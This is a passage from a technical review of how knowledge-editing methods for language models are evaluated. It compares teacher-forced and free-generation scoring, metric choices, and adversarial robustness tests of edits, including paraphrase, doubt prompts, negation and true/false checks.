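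$$\Delta W\,\delta=G\,(I+K^{\top}C^{-1}K)^{-1}\,K^{\top}C^{-1}\delta ,$$

so the same assumption would make $D$ almost zero.

$D>R$ also does not guarantee failure, contrary to what they assume. Both distances are averages, and $R$ describes random noise, while a change of wording moves the vector in a particular direction. On 2,000 new instruction-style queries, MEMIT-Merge reached 75.5% edit success with Qwen, compared with 26.0% for the unedited model. Their editor, RoSE, drops $C$ and uses several phrasings of each fact during editing. It reached 86.7%, with 63.8% on paraphrases.

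### How a test can supply the answer

Most of the tests so far let the model write freely, but many editing benchmarks use teacher forcing. Suppose an edit should make the model answer "Horacio Coppola" when someone asks whom the photographer Grete Stern married. In ordinary use, the model predicts each token from the ones it has already written, so an answer that starts with "Juan" will probably end wrongly too. Under teacher forcing, the tester puts the correct answer into the input, and the model predicts each token from the correct ones before it. The model can miss "Horacio" and still predict "Coppola" because the correct first name is in the input. If each name is one token, it scores 50% for an answer it would never have written. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that teacher forcing is also convenient because the whole prediction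 takes a single pass through the model.

Teacher forcing inflates the score more for longer answers. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$ when the earlier tokens are right, the teacher-forced score averages $p$, but the chance of writing all $n$ tokens correctly is $p^n$. With $p=0.9$ and four tokens, the score averages 90%, but the model writes the whole answer correctly 66% of the time.

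In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) scored the same edits to LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct in three ways: with teacher forcing, with free generation and exact matching, and with a second language model as judge. RLEdit and UltraEdit are recent learned editors.

| Model | Teacher forcing | Free generation | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 45.7% | 18.1% | 34.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 78.0% | 84.4% |
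| RLEdit | 93.6% | 72.5% | 58.9% |
| UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% | 56.6% |

The unedited model scores 45.7% on the new answers with teacher forcing, which means that much of the inflation does not come from editing. AlphaEdit's gain over the unedited model is larger in free generation (60 points) than with teacher forcing (50 points). UltraEdit's gain is slightly smaller in free generation (40 points) than with teacher forcing (44 points).

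Teacher forcing can also make progress during editing look better than it is. Many methods measure progress by the loss on a text whose earlier words are all correct. *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) points out that a new fact may then look like a natural continuation of the passage before the model has learned it. Without the passage, edited models struggle to recall its facts, especially those that come later in it.

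### Four changes to the test

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much such choices matter. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, three ordinary question-answering benchmarks. GPT-4 identified the subject of each question and wrote a paraphrase. Each model received only the questions it had answered wrongly (10,213 to 12,715, depending on the model), so the edits correct real mistakes and the score before editing is zero.

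The editing methods tested were FT-M (fine-tuning on every token of the new answer), MEND, a refined version of ROME, MEMIT, GRACE and WISE. The models were Llama-2-7B-chat, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, although MEND does not run on Llama-3. Each edit started from the original model. The two versions of the test differ in four parts.

| Part | Usual editing test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The bare question | The question after a task instruction |
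| Generation | Teacher forcing | Free generation |
| End of the answer | At the length of the correct answer | At a natural stop, such as a full stop or line break |
| Scoring | Share of matching tokens | GPT-4o-mini judges the answer right or wrong |

Averaged over all methods and models, the scores fell on every fact set.

| Fact set | Edit success, usual → realistic | Generalization, usual → realistic |
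|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 0.956 → 0.438 | 0.792 → 0.400 |
| CounterFact | 0.965 → 0.557 | 0.405 → 0.283 |
| QAEdit | 0.956 → 0.389 | 0.779 → 0.351 |

The two older sets show similar drops, so harder questions cannot be the main reason. Paraphrasing isn't the main reason either, because it lowers the average in the realistic test on QAEdit by only 4 points (0.389 to 0.351), while changing the test lowers it by 57.

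To find out which part was responsible, Yang and colleagues varied one part at a time, using Llama-3-8B on 3,000 QAEdit questions. Their results form a sequence in which each row keeps the changes from the rows above.

| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.965 | 0.998 | 0.908 |
| With a task instruction | 0.937 | 0.930 | 0.907 | 0.412 | 0.838 |
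| With free generation | 0.800 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.036 | 0.592 |
| With a judge | 0.751 | 0.783 | 0.704 | 0.003 | 0.482 |
| With a natural stop | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.529 | 0.000 | 0.108 |

The instruction is one line telling the model to answer the question, plus labels for the question and the answer. Adding it lowers ROME's score by 5.5 points and GRACE's by 59. ROME's modest loss fits the wide radius Liu and colleagues measured for isolated edits, but the instruction evidently moves many inputs outside the radius of GRACE's stored keys. GRACE's failure is thus largely a real lack of robustness, while most of ROME's drop appears only when the test stops supplying the answer and its length.

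How much each step changes the score depends on the order of the steps. Without the instruction, natural stopping lowers ROME's score from 0.954 to 0.478 and FT-M's from 1.000 to 0.202. With the instruction, both end above 0.5, so the instruction weakens the edit but also helps the model finish its answer. The absolute scores are less certain. For ROME under realistic conditions, the paper reports 0.691 on the full set of Llama-3 questions, compared with 0.556 on the random sample of 3,000. Sampling alone should not cause a difference that large, so some other setting probably changed too.

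### Is a model that cannot stop a failed edit?

Natural stopping causes the largest drop for most editors, and that drop is the hardest to interpret. Yang and colleagues give examples of three problems. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Another correctly named Mary Kom but added irrelevant facts about boxing. A third correctly answered "April 1st" but then made a false statement about when the day ends.

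The paper's instructions tell the judge to count a repeated correct answer as wrong. The Röntgen edit therefore fails, even though a user would learn the right name from the answer. The false addition about April is more serious because it could mislead someone. Separate counts for repetition, irrelevant additions and errors would show how often the fact itself is lost, but the paper reports only the combined score.

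A comparison with the unedited model is missing here too. QAEdit contains only questions the model got wrong, so it can't show whether the model stopped properly after correct answers before the edit. Mistral-7B is a base model not trained for conversation, and such models often keep generating text after an answer. A tester could use the same procedure to test the unedited model on questions it knows, then subtract its failures from the edited model's.

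Gu and colleagues argue that judging long outputs against short correct answers introduces considerable bias. They note that the correct answers in most editing datasets have fewer than five tokens, while evaluation templates often let the model write up to 512. A test can also be unfair in the opposite direction. When Suresh and Hariharan adapted their AlphaEdit tests to newer models, one score was low because of the prompt's formatting, although the edit had worked.

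### After 1,000 edits

Real deployments need more than one correction, so Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 QAEdit edits to each model, one after another, and tested all the edits at the end. Each cell gives edit success in the usual test and in the realistic one.

| Editor | Llama-2-7B-chat | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 0.973 → 0.531 | 0.960 → 0.454 | 0.925 → 0.229 |
| MEND | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.000 → 0.000 | not tested |
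| ROME | 0.114 → 0.001 | 0.059 → 0.001 | 0.034 → 0.001 |
| MEMIT | 0.057 → 0.002 | 0.058 → 0.002 | 0.000 → 0.000 |
| GRACE | 0.370 → 0.015 | 0.416 → 0.018 | 0.368 → 0.022 |
| WISE | 0.802 → 0.195 | 0.735 → 0.060 | 0.526 → 0.072 |

The scoring matters a great deal for WISE and FT-M, but hardly at all for MEND, ROME and MEMIT, whose edits already fail in the lenient test. The paper gives an average of 9.3% in the realistic test for all methods except FT-M, but the table shows that this figure includes FT-M. Without FT-M, the average is about 3%. FT-M alone averages 40.5%, but it damages the rest of the model, with locality between 0.004 and 0.204 in the realistic test.

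Implementation seems to matter as well. On ZsRE with Llama-2, GRACE scored 0.317 in the usual test after 1,000 edits, whereas the WISE developers reported 0.93. Batch size also made a difference. MEMIT did best with all its edits in one batch and FT-M with one edit at a time, but neither reached 30% in these experiments on Llama-3.

*Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same lead author, showed that a poor training procedure had caused much of fine-tuning's failure. Editing studies usually train on one fact until the model has learned it before moving to the next, so later facts overwrite earlier ones. Yang, Tang and colleagues instead went through all 1,000 facts repeatedly, as in ordinary training, while still updating on one fact at a time. On ZsRE with LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, FT-M's edit success rose from 75.3% to 99.7% and its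 generalization from 67.2% to 91.8%. The method requires keeping the earlier facts and training on them again whenever new ones arrive, which they consider manageable in practice. Rewording remained a problem in some settings. On CounterFact with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, edit success was 99.9% but generalization was only 35.4%.

Newer editors have narrowed the gap between teacher-forced and free-generation scores but have not closed it. In *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, Jung, Son and Lim (2026) applied a long sequence of edits from a corrected version of MQuAKE to LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct. AlphaEdit's edit success was 0.912 with teacher forcing and 0.604 with free generation. Their method, GLIME, which rehearses earlier edits and trains on general examples of good and bad responses, scored 0.937 and 0.830. On paraphrases with free generation, GLIME scored 0.800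 and AlphaEdit 0.514. When the question was multiple choice and included both the old and the new answer, the model edited with GLIME chose the new one 63.3% of the time, compared with 43.4% for AlphaEdit.

### Do rankings depend on the metric?

The usual test can misrank editors because it inflates some scores more than others. On QAEdit with Llama-3, GRACE comes second of five in the usual test (0.999) but last in the realistic one (0.018), while ROME moves from third to first. In Gu and colleagues' comparison, however, AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit keep the same order under all three scoring methods.

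In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) directly studied how editors rank, comparing MEMIT with LoRA and two methods that put facts into the prompt. Of these two, the in-context editor inserts every edit in the batch, while the context retriever inserts only the four most similar to the question. They used 2,048 examples from each of four datasets and made 16 edits at a time. The table shows the CounterFact results for GPT-J under three scoring rules.

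| Editor | New answer likelier than old | Correct tokens, teacher forcing | New answer in generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 0.866 | 0.312 | 0.462 |
| Context retriever | 0.800 | 0.365 | 0.505 |
| In-context | 0.794 | 0.391 | 0.511 |
| LoRA | 0.688 | 0.356 | 0.442 |
| Unedited | 0.614 | 0.095 | 0.200 |

MEMIT scores highest under the rule its developers chose for CounterFact, but lowest on correct tokens. The paper also describes it as last on generated text, although LoRA scores slightly lower in the paper's table. The pattern is the same for GPT2-XL. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* likewise requires an exact match for success, because the new answer can be more likely than the old one even when the model writes something else.

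Absolute gains vary even more than ranks. On MQuAKE, MEMIT barely improves on the unedited GPT-J when scored by correct tokens (0.211 against 0.204), but scores three times as high as the unedited model on generated text (0.153 against 0.050). On RippleEdits, the unedited model beats every editor on generated text, partly because the benchmark includes questions whose answers should stay the same. Averaging these questions with those whose answers should change can therefore favour leaving the model unedited.

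Searching generated text for the right answer can also inflate the success rate, because the answer may appear in an unrelated statement. In one case, the model was expected to say that the politician Alcide De Gasperi worked in Rome. It wrote about the Italian Parliament and later mentioned that he was born in Rome, which counted as a success. Pohl and colleagues checked 200 examples by hand, most of them chosen because the match appeared late in the text, and found that false matches became more common beyond about 30 tokens. At 24 tokens, exact matching agreed with the human raters on 88 to 92% of examples, depending on the dataset. A 32-billion-parameter model used as a judge agreed on 90 to 96%, but a 7-billion-parameter one agreed on only 63 to 76%, so replacing exact matching with a weak judge would make the test less accurate.

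Rankings also changed with the number of simultaneous edits, which Pohl and colleagues varied from 1 to 2,048. With small batches, the two prompt-based editors beat MEMIT on MQuAKE and RippleEdits. With more than 64 edits, the in-context editor dropped sharply on zsRE and CounterFact because the facts no longer fitted into the model's context window. MEMIT's performance fell less as the batches grew. LoRA's results were erratic, partly because Pohl and colleagues had tuned it for batches of 16 and kept those settings for other batch sizes. They tested only GPT-J and GPT2-XL, and a newer model with a longer context window could hold many more facts in its prompt.

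## What do adversarial tests show about an edit?

Ordinary-use tests measure average behaviour, whereas an adversarial test looks for inputs that make the model fail. For image classifiers this is usually a search. Given a photograph $x$ with the correct label $y$, the attacker looks for the small change $\delta$ that raises the loss $\mathcal L$ the most:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

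The norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and $\epsilon$ caps it. If $\epsilon$ is small enough, people can't see the difference, so the correct label stays the same. Two laboratories that use the same $\epsilon$ attack within the same limits, and a larger $\epsilon$ lets the attacker change each pixel more.

Text has no such cap, because the number of changed words is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. Adding the single word "not" reverses a sentence, while "What is Michael Jordan's sport?" shares few words with "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and has the same answer. Someone therefore has to check, by hand or with a rule or a second model, whether the correct answer is still the same. Critics can dispute that judgement, so a reported failure may turn out to be a bad question. Most adversarial tests of edited language models also use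 a few hand-written templates instead of a search. They find the worst case among those templates, which doesn't guarantee how the model behaves over a whole region of inputs.

For the edit that makes Michael Jordan a baseball player, the expected answer depends on what the added words do:

| Change to the prompt | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| A passage about basketball comes first | Baseball |
| The user doubts the new answer but gives no evidence | Baseball |
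| "The sport Michael Jordan plays is not" | Anything except baseball |
| "True or false: Michael Jordan plays baseball" | True |

An edited model can fail the first two tests by dropping the new answer too easily, and the third by giving the new answer where it is wrong. An editing method that makes the new answer harder to change could pass the first two tests but do worse on the third.

### Bringing back the old answer

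Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to ordinary prompts but returns to the old one when certain text comes first. Let $o$ be the old answer, $o^*$ the new one, $x$ a prompt about the edited fact, and $a$ the added text. An edit is then superficial if

$$f'(x)=o^*\quad\text{and}\quad f'(a\oplus x)=o,$$

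where $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text. They use three kinds of added text: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer (at most three sentences), the old answer repeated several times, and a question that links the subject to the old answer, such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" None of these changes which answer is correct.

They report how often the model outputs the old answer and how often it gives the old answer a higher probability than the new one. The table shows the first of these rates for Llama-3-8B on CounterFact facts. On plain prompts, all five editors had an edit success of at least 98%.

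| Editor | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49.5% | 30.7% | 29.1% |
| MEND | 35.2% | 34.5% | 33.7% |
| ROME | 55.0% | 61.7% | 38.4% |
| MEMIT | 52.8% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5% | 68.2% | 34.5% |

These rates do not show how common superficial editing is, because Xie and colleagues kept only cases in which a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND had already gone back to the old answer. This selection makes the set useful for studying the failure, much as ImageNet-A is useful for studying photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassifies. It also makes AlphaEdit's result more striking, because the cases were not selected for AlphaEdit's failures. The sample is small. Nearly all the percentages in the Wikipedia column are multiples of 1/91, which suggests 91 prompts and a standard error of about 5 points.

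Rankings differed between models. When the old answer was repeated, Qwen2.5-7B edited with MEMIT went back to it in 31% of cases, and Qwen2.5-14B did so in 79%. How often an edited model outputs the old answer can also differ widely from how often it gives that answer a higher probability than the new one. With ZsRE facts and Wikipedia summaries, Qwen2.5-14B edited with MEMIT output the old answer in 32% of cases but gave it the higher probability in 95%. In most of that 95%, the model apparently wrote something else.

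To find out where the old answer comes from, Xie and colleagues looked at attention heads, the parallel units that move information between tokens. Some heads in the later layers carried the old answer to the end of the prompt. Switching these heads off in a ROME-edited Llama-3 lowered the old answer's average probability from 57% to 36%, but raised the new answer's only from 16% to 21%, so the heads are only part of the cause. ROME rewrites a feed-forward block and leaves the attention weights unchanged, so an old route to the answer could plausibly survive. Researchers had already reported in 2023 that they could often recover facts that an edit had supposedly deleted.

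However, the heads may simply be copying a word from the prompt instead of retrieving a memory. The repetition and the question always contain the old answer, and a Wikipedia summary of it normally will too. Xie and colleagues do not report two comparisons that could help check this. The first would repeat a third answer, neither old nor new. If "hockey, hockey, hockey" makes the edited model say hockey as often as "basketball, basketball, basketball" makes it say basketball, the old fact is not resurfacing. The second would repeat a wrong answer before asking an unedited model about a fact it knows, to show how easily the text misleads a model even without an edit.

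### Doubting the model

A more conversational attack tells the model that it is wrong. In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) use two doubt prompts that Ma and colleagues introduced in 2024. Both begin with the original prompt and the new answer. In the milder one, the user objects that this "contradicts my understanding" and asks the model to rethink. The stronger one states the old fact, adds a line in which the model seems to agree and apologise, then asks again. A model passes if it still gives the new answer.

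The table covers 120 CounterFact edits. MEGA, Cao and colleagues' own method, steers the model's internal activations as SAKE does, without changing the weights.

| Editor | GPT2-XL: plain | Mild doubt | Strong doubt | LLaMA2-7B: plain | Mild doubt | Strong doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 97% | 17% | 3% | 45% | 1% | 66% |
| ROME | 100% | 36% | 7% | 100% | 3% | 41% |
| MEMIT | 81% | 25% | 3% | 100% | 12% | 54% |
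| IKE | 99% | 6% | 1% | 100% | 0% | 5% |
| SAKE | 99% | 99% | 99% | 98% | 92% | 96% |
| MEGA | 99% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

IKE, which puts the new fact in the prompt, scores worst in every doubt column, so a fact supplied this way is evidently easy to argue away. In Ma and colleagues' ordinary-use tests, however, IKE did best with long texts and pronouns.

"Strong" and "mild" are also only loose measures of severity. On LLaMA2, the three editors that change weights did much better under strong doubt than under mild doubt, and fine-tuning did better under strong doubt (66%) than with no doubt at all (45%). A likely reason is that both doubt prompts contain the new answer, so the model can copy it. One of Cao and colleagues' weaker settings for GPT2-XL gave the new answer to only 16% of plain prompts but scored 100% under mild doubt. A doubt score therefore means little unless the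 edit also works on plain prompts.

It is also unclear how much of the weight editors' failure comes from editing. A model might change its answer just as readily when a user doubts a fact it learned in ordinary training. Running the unedited model with its original answer and the same two prompts would test this, but Cao and colleagues do not report such a run. Their nearest equivalent is a setting that steers only the first layer and changes almost nothing. It gave the new answer in 7% of cases under mild doubt and in none under strong doubt, so copying alone explains little of ROME's 36% on GPT2-XL. It does not show how often GPT2-XL keeps its answer when a user doubts a fact it learned in ordinary training.

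### Offering both answers

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use multiple-choice questions to attack edits in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*. They offer the edited model the old and the new answer and ask it to describe the subject before or after choosing. They swap the order of the options and of the instructions because models often favour one position. A second language model then checks for self-refutation, in which the edited model states the new answer as true, explicitly denies it, and ends with a different answer. In one example, a model edited with AlphaEdit chose association football as the sport with halfbacks, then wrote that the correct answer should be American football.

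The self-refutation rate covers only edits for which the model gave the new answer to a direct question. An edit counts as self-refuting if any response to either kind of question shows the pattern. On facts from MQuAKE's two-hop questions, the rate on Llama-3.1-8B was 24.2% for MEMIT, 29.4% for AlphaEdit and 47.3% for AdaLoRA, a form of low-rank fine-tuning. WISE's rate was 19.3% on that model but 74.5% on Qwen2.5-7B.

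Counting an edit as failed after one bad response is appropriate in an adversarial test, but the failure rate then depends on the number of prompts. If each of four versions of a question had an independent 8% chance of producing a self-refutation, 28% of edits would fail $(1-0.92^4)$. Failure rates from tests with different numbers of prompts are therefore not comparable.

Unlike most work in this area, Li and colleagues also tested unedited models. They made each model begin its response with "The answer is", followed by the new answer, and then let it continue freely. Qwen2.5 contradicted itself in up to 95.6% of cases. Because the weights had not been changed, they conclude that the conflict is inherent in overwriting isolated facts.

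That conclusion goes too far. An unedited model still holds the old fact, and a good model should correct a false statement inserted into its answer. The 95.6% is better read as the baseline rate without editing. Against that baseline, MEMIT and AlphaEdit removed much of the tendency to return to the old answer, since their combined rates on Qwen2.5 were about 30%. Li and colleagues anticipate the objection that their test erases nothing, and reply that existing editors rely on shallow shortcuts and don't erase the old fact either. But the difference between 30% and 96% suggests that editors do more than make the model produce a given first sentence.

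They reduced self-refutation by giving the model a reason why the fact had changed. Adding a made-up news article with such a reason to the prompt cut the unedited model's self-refutation rate from 95.6% to 6.6%. They then trained models to reason as if they had read such an article, which lowered the rate to between 4.4% and 11.9% on the invented MQuAKE facts and to 0.5% on real changes over time. Some of the older editors did much better on real changes than on invented facts. AlphaEdit's rate on Llama-3.1 was 29.4% on invented facts and 5.4% on real changes, though on Qwen2.5 the two rates were nearly the same (30.8% and 30.1%). The test on real changes is easier, because the unedited models already answered about three quarters of its questions correctly. Still, tests on invented facts probably exaggerate how often an edited model would contradict itself after a routine update.

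### "Is" and "is not"

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* starts from an analogy between model editing and adversarial attacks. An attacker adds faint noise to a picture of a panda so that a classifier answers "gibbon", though the picture looks no more like a gibbon than before. An editor changes a few weights so that a language model answers "English" when asked for the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue. Both look for a small change that produces a chosen output, and the usual editing objective doesn't specify when that output would be wrong. The edit may therefore rely on a shortcut, a cue that produces the right answer on the test without depending on what the prompt means. Here the cue would be the name itself, so the model would answer "English" after "Darrieux" whatever the rest of the sentence asks.

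The paper uses negation to test whether edits work this way, since the analogy does not establish that they do. The researchers made each edit in a plain form ("The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English") and a negated form ("is not English"), and tested both with plain and negated queries. They counted how often the model wrote "English" exactly. If the edit carried the meaning of the sentence, the count should be high when the edit and query are both plain or both negated, and low otherwise.

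The researchers used nine editors: MEMIT, AlphaEdit, RECT, EMMET, PMET, PRUNE, AdaEdit, NAMET and MEMIT-LTI. All nine find the layers that matter most and rewrite the association there. The researchers made 2,000 edits per dataset, in sequential batches of 100, and added AlphaEdit's protection of earlier edits to every editor. MEMIT's results on Llama-3-8B are representative. The last column gives the range over all nine editors for plain edits with negated queries.

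| Dataset | Plain edit, plain query | Plain edit, negated query | Negated edit, negated query | Negated edit, plain query | Nine editors: plain edit, negated query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiCounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 97.8% | 81.5% | 66.9–76.7% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 94.8% | 83.5% | 83.0–88.6% |
| WikiCounterFact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 73.7% | 43.6% | 4.2–8.2% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 95.6% | 79.0% | 52.4–64.9% |

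On three of the four datasets, the edited model usually outputs that Darrieux's mother tongue is not English, even though the edit was meant to make it English. This fits how these editors work, since "not" comes after the name and so doesn't change the name's key.

The paper's claim that all nine methods "collapse entirely" on all four datasets is too strong. On WikiCounterFact, MEMIT gives the new answer to only 6.2% of negated queries, and the other eight editors do about as well. The same holds for Qwen2.5-7B, with 14.8% for MEMIT on WikiCounterFact and between 46% and 89% on the other datasets. The paper's text describes these wrong answers as more common on WikiCounterFact than elsewhere, but its table shows the opposite.

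The WikiCounterFact results don't show that edited models handle negation correctly either. Under the more lenient rule, which compares probabilities, the model rates the new answer as more likely than the old one on 80.3% of the same negated queries. After "is not", a model that had taken in the edit should favor the old answer, which is now false. So the 6.2% may mean that the model usually continues with some other phrase, not that it understands the negation. In the reverse pairing, a negated edit also made the model give the supposedly wrong answer to 43.6% of plain queries. That pairing is a strange test, however, because a negated edit directs the editor to make "English" more likely after "is not", and the editor's input includes no sentence in which "English" would be a mistake.

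### What the unedited model would have said

The paper reports no negation results for unedited models, so it is unclear how much of the failure the edits caused. Language models were already bad at negation before editing. For instance, Hase and colleagues' small model was about as inconsistent on negated statements before its edits as after.

Two baselines would help. The first is how often the unedited model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French". Every such answer contradicts a fact stored in the model, so it shows the same failure without an edit. If this rate were 60% on MultiCounterFact, only about 9 of MEMIT's 69.4 points would be above this baseline, compared with about 64 if the rate were 5%. The second is how often the unedited model completes the same prompt with "English". That answer is correct before the edit, because Darrieux's mother tongue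 is French, and the edited model may just keep producing it. A low rate would rule out that explanation.

A model that outputs both "is English" and "is not English" for the same person is unreliable for users, whatever caused the contradiction. The baselines help in deciding what to fix, because if the unedited model fails just as often, a better editing method will not help much.

### True or false?

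The other test in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* keeps the fact but changes the form of the answer. The prompt tells the model to act as a strict fact-checker and judge a statement such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English". The correct response is "True", so merely linking the name to the word "English" is not enough to produce it.

| MEMIT | Qwen2.5-7B: new answer | Qwen2.5-7B: "True" | Llama-3-8B: new answer | Llama-3-8B: "True" |
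|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiCounterFact | 93.4% | 37.3% | 98.2% | 64.6% |
| ZsRE | 96.5% | 48.8% | 95.4% | 64.4% |
| WikiCounterFact | 58.0% | 13.6% | 77.5% | 60.9% |
| MQuAKE | 69.9% | 14.9% | 96.7% | 32.8% |

The drop is large on both models, but its size depends heavily on the model and the dataset. The paper's statement that every method does worse has exceptions. For example, Qwen2.5 edited with EMMET on MQuAKE facts gave the new answer to 38.2% of queries but accepted 74.1% of the statements.

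EMMET's result points to a weakness in the test. Every correct answer is "True", so a damaged model that answers "True" to everything would score 100%, and one that answers "False" to everything would score zero. Adding the old statement ("The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is French"), which the model should now reject, would reveal both kinds of damage.

Here the researchers did run the unedited models, but only to filter the examples. They removed statements that the unedited model answered with neither "True" nor "False", and those it answered "True" both before and after the edit. Every "True" in the score is therefore a change from "False", so MEMIT changed the model's answer on 37.3% of the remaining MultiCounterFact statements. The filter is slightly unfair to the editing methods, however, because it counts statements that went from "True" to "False" as failures but drops those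 that stayed "True". The paper does not report how an unedited model scores on true facts that it learned in training. If Qwen2.5, in its role as a strict fact-checker, answered "True" to only 80% of those, the realistic target for an edit would be 80% rather than 100%.

The two columns also differ in prompt format. Editors usually work with a bare sentence, while the fact-checking prompt surrounds the statement with instructions. Earlier tests showed that a single line of instruction can weaken an edit, so some of the 56-point gap on MultiCounterFact may come from the format rather than a shortcut. Asking for the new answer inside the same fact-checking format would separate the two effects.

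Together, the negation and true-or-false results make a good case that these nine editors store something closer to a link between a name and a word than to a belief. They do not support the paper's broader doubt about whether editing is feasible at all, because all nine methods belong to one family and the paper leaves out added memories, learned editors and new facts in the prompt. SAKE and MEGA, which resist doubt well, would be interesting to test with negation. If "is" and "is not" fall within the same permitted distance, both methods would steer the model to the new answer in both cases.

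### Attacking the rest of the model

The tests so far all concern the edit, but Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *KnowledgeSmith*, also attacked the model as a whole. They applied AlphaEdit to models with 1 to 123 billion parameters, then asked misleading questions, such as ones that combine unrelated concepts. They measured accuracy under attack relative to original accuracy, which helps separate lost robustness from a general loss of ability. They concluded that editing harms stability under attack. An unlearning method, which removes knowledge instead of replacing it, preserved more of that stability but changed the target facts less.

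Luo and colleagues also measured a conflict rate, the share of queries on which a model supports statements that cannot both be true, such as Paris being the capital of both France and Germany. Editing often raised this rate among facts related to the edited one. The rate usefully supplements negation tests because it measures contradictions in what the model accepts and does not depend on how the model completes one awkward sentence.

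### Training against attacks

For image classifiers, the best-known defence is adversarial training, which includes the attack in the training process:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

The inner step finds the worst small change to each example, and the outer step adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that even this change does little harm. *Beyond Binary Edits* (2026) adapts the idea to edits of models that read both images and text. Its inner step, Latent Adversarial Robustification, gets around the lack of a norm for text by working on embeddings, the vectors that represent the input inside the model. (Researchers also use changes to embeddings to measure an edit's side effects.) It joins the image and text embeddings into one vector $z$ and looks for

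$$\delta_i^*=\underset{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}{\arg\max}\ \mathcal L_{\text{ce}}\big(f_\theta(z+\delta),\,y^*\big),$$

where $y^*$ is the new answer and $\mathcal L_{\text{ce}}$ is the cross-entropy loss. An exact search would be slow, so the method takes a single gradient step from a random starting point, and does this four times for each edit.

The outer step differs from ordinary adversarial training. Instead of minimising the loss on the four variants, it pulls their internal representations at the edited layer towards that of the original input. The method scales the five vectors to length 1, stacks them in a matrix and computes its singular values $\sigma_1\ge\dots\ge\sigma_5$, which measure how the vectors spread over different directions. The full objective is

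$$\mathcal L_{\text{rel}}+\mathcal L_{\text{loc}}+\beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{align}},\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{align}}=-\log\frac{e^{\sigma_1/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{5}e^{\sigma_j/\tau}}$$

The first two terms are the usual ones for edit success and locality, and the experiments use $\beta=10$ and $\tau=4$. If the five vectors are all at right angles to each other, every singular value is 1 and $\mathcal L_{\text{align}}=\ln 5\approx1.61$. If they are identical, $\sigma_1=\sqrt5$, the other singular values are zero, and the loss reaches its minimum of about 1.19. Vectors that point in exactly opposite directions would also reach this minimum, although the paper states that it occurs only when all the vectors agree. This is unlikely to matter with perturbations this small. More importantly, unlike in ordinary adversarial training, nothing in the objective directly lowers the loss on the worst case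 that the inner step found.

The largest gain came from adding the method to WISE on BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images and writes captions. The table shows generalization. In the middle rows, other inputs replace the adversarial variants.

| BLIP-2 edited with WISE | Questions about images | Captions |
|---|---|---|
| WISE alone | 84.80% | 82.54% |
| New method, original inputs only | 92.00% | 84.14% |
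| New method, similar sentences | 92.00% | 84.93% |
| New method, adversarial variants | 93.97% | 86.22% |

Adversarial variants add about 2 points on each task, so most of the 9-point gain on questions appears without them. It is unclear where the other 7 points come from, because if the "original inputs" are copies of one example, their representations already agree and the alignment term has nothing to correct. The size of the perturbation hardly mattered. Generalization on captions stayed between 85.8% and 86.2% as $\epsilon$ rose from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-1}$. Random noise of the same size might work as well as the adversarial search, but the paper does not compare the two.

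Elsewhere the gains were smaller. With MEND on BLIP-2, generalization rose from 94.2% to 94.7% on questions and from 60.3% to 62.6% on captions. On MiniGPT-4, WISE improved by less than half a point on either task. After 100 sequential edits to BLIP-2, WISE with the new method again generalized much better on questions than WISE alone (50.9% against 34.9%), but its locality on unrelated image questions was lower (3.4% against 7.3%). Locality was already very poor after one edit, at 9.0% for WISE alone and 9.7% with the new method, while MEND with the new method kept it at 93.8%. WISE, the editor with the biggest improvement in generalization, had therefore changed most of the model's answers to unrelated images. The new method takes modestly more time, 5% on BLIP-2 and 33% on MiniGPT-4.

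*Beyond Binary Edits* measures generalization on the benchmark's own rephrased questions and images. After adversarially training an image classifier, researchers normally attack it again, often with a stronger search than they used in training. Without such an attack, the paper's results show better average generalization but don't establish better worst-case robustness.

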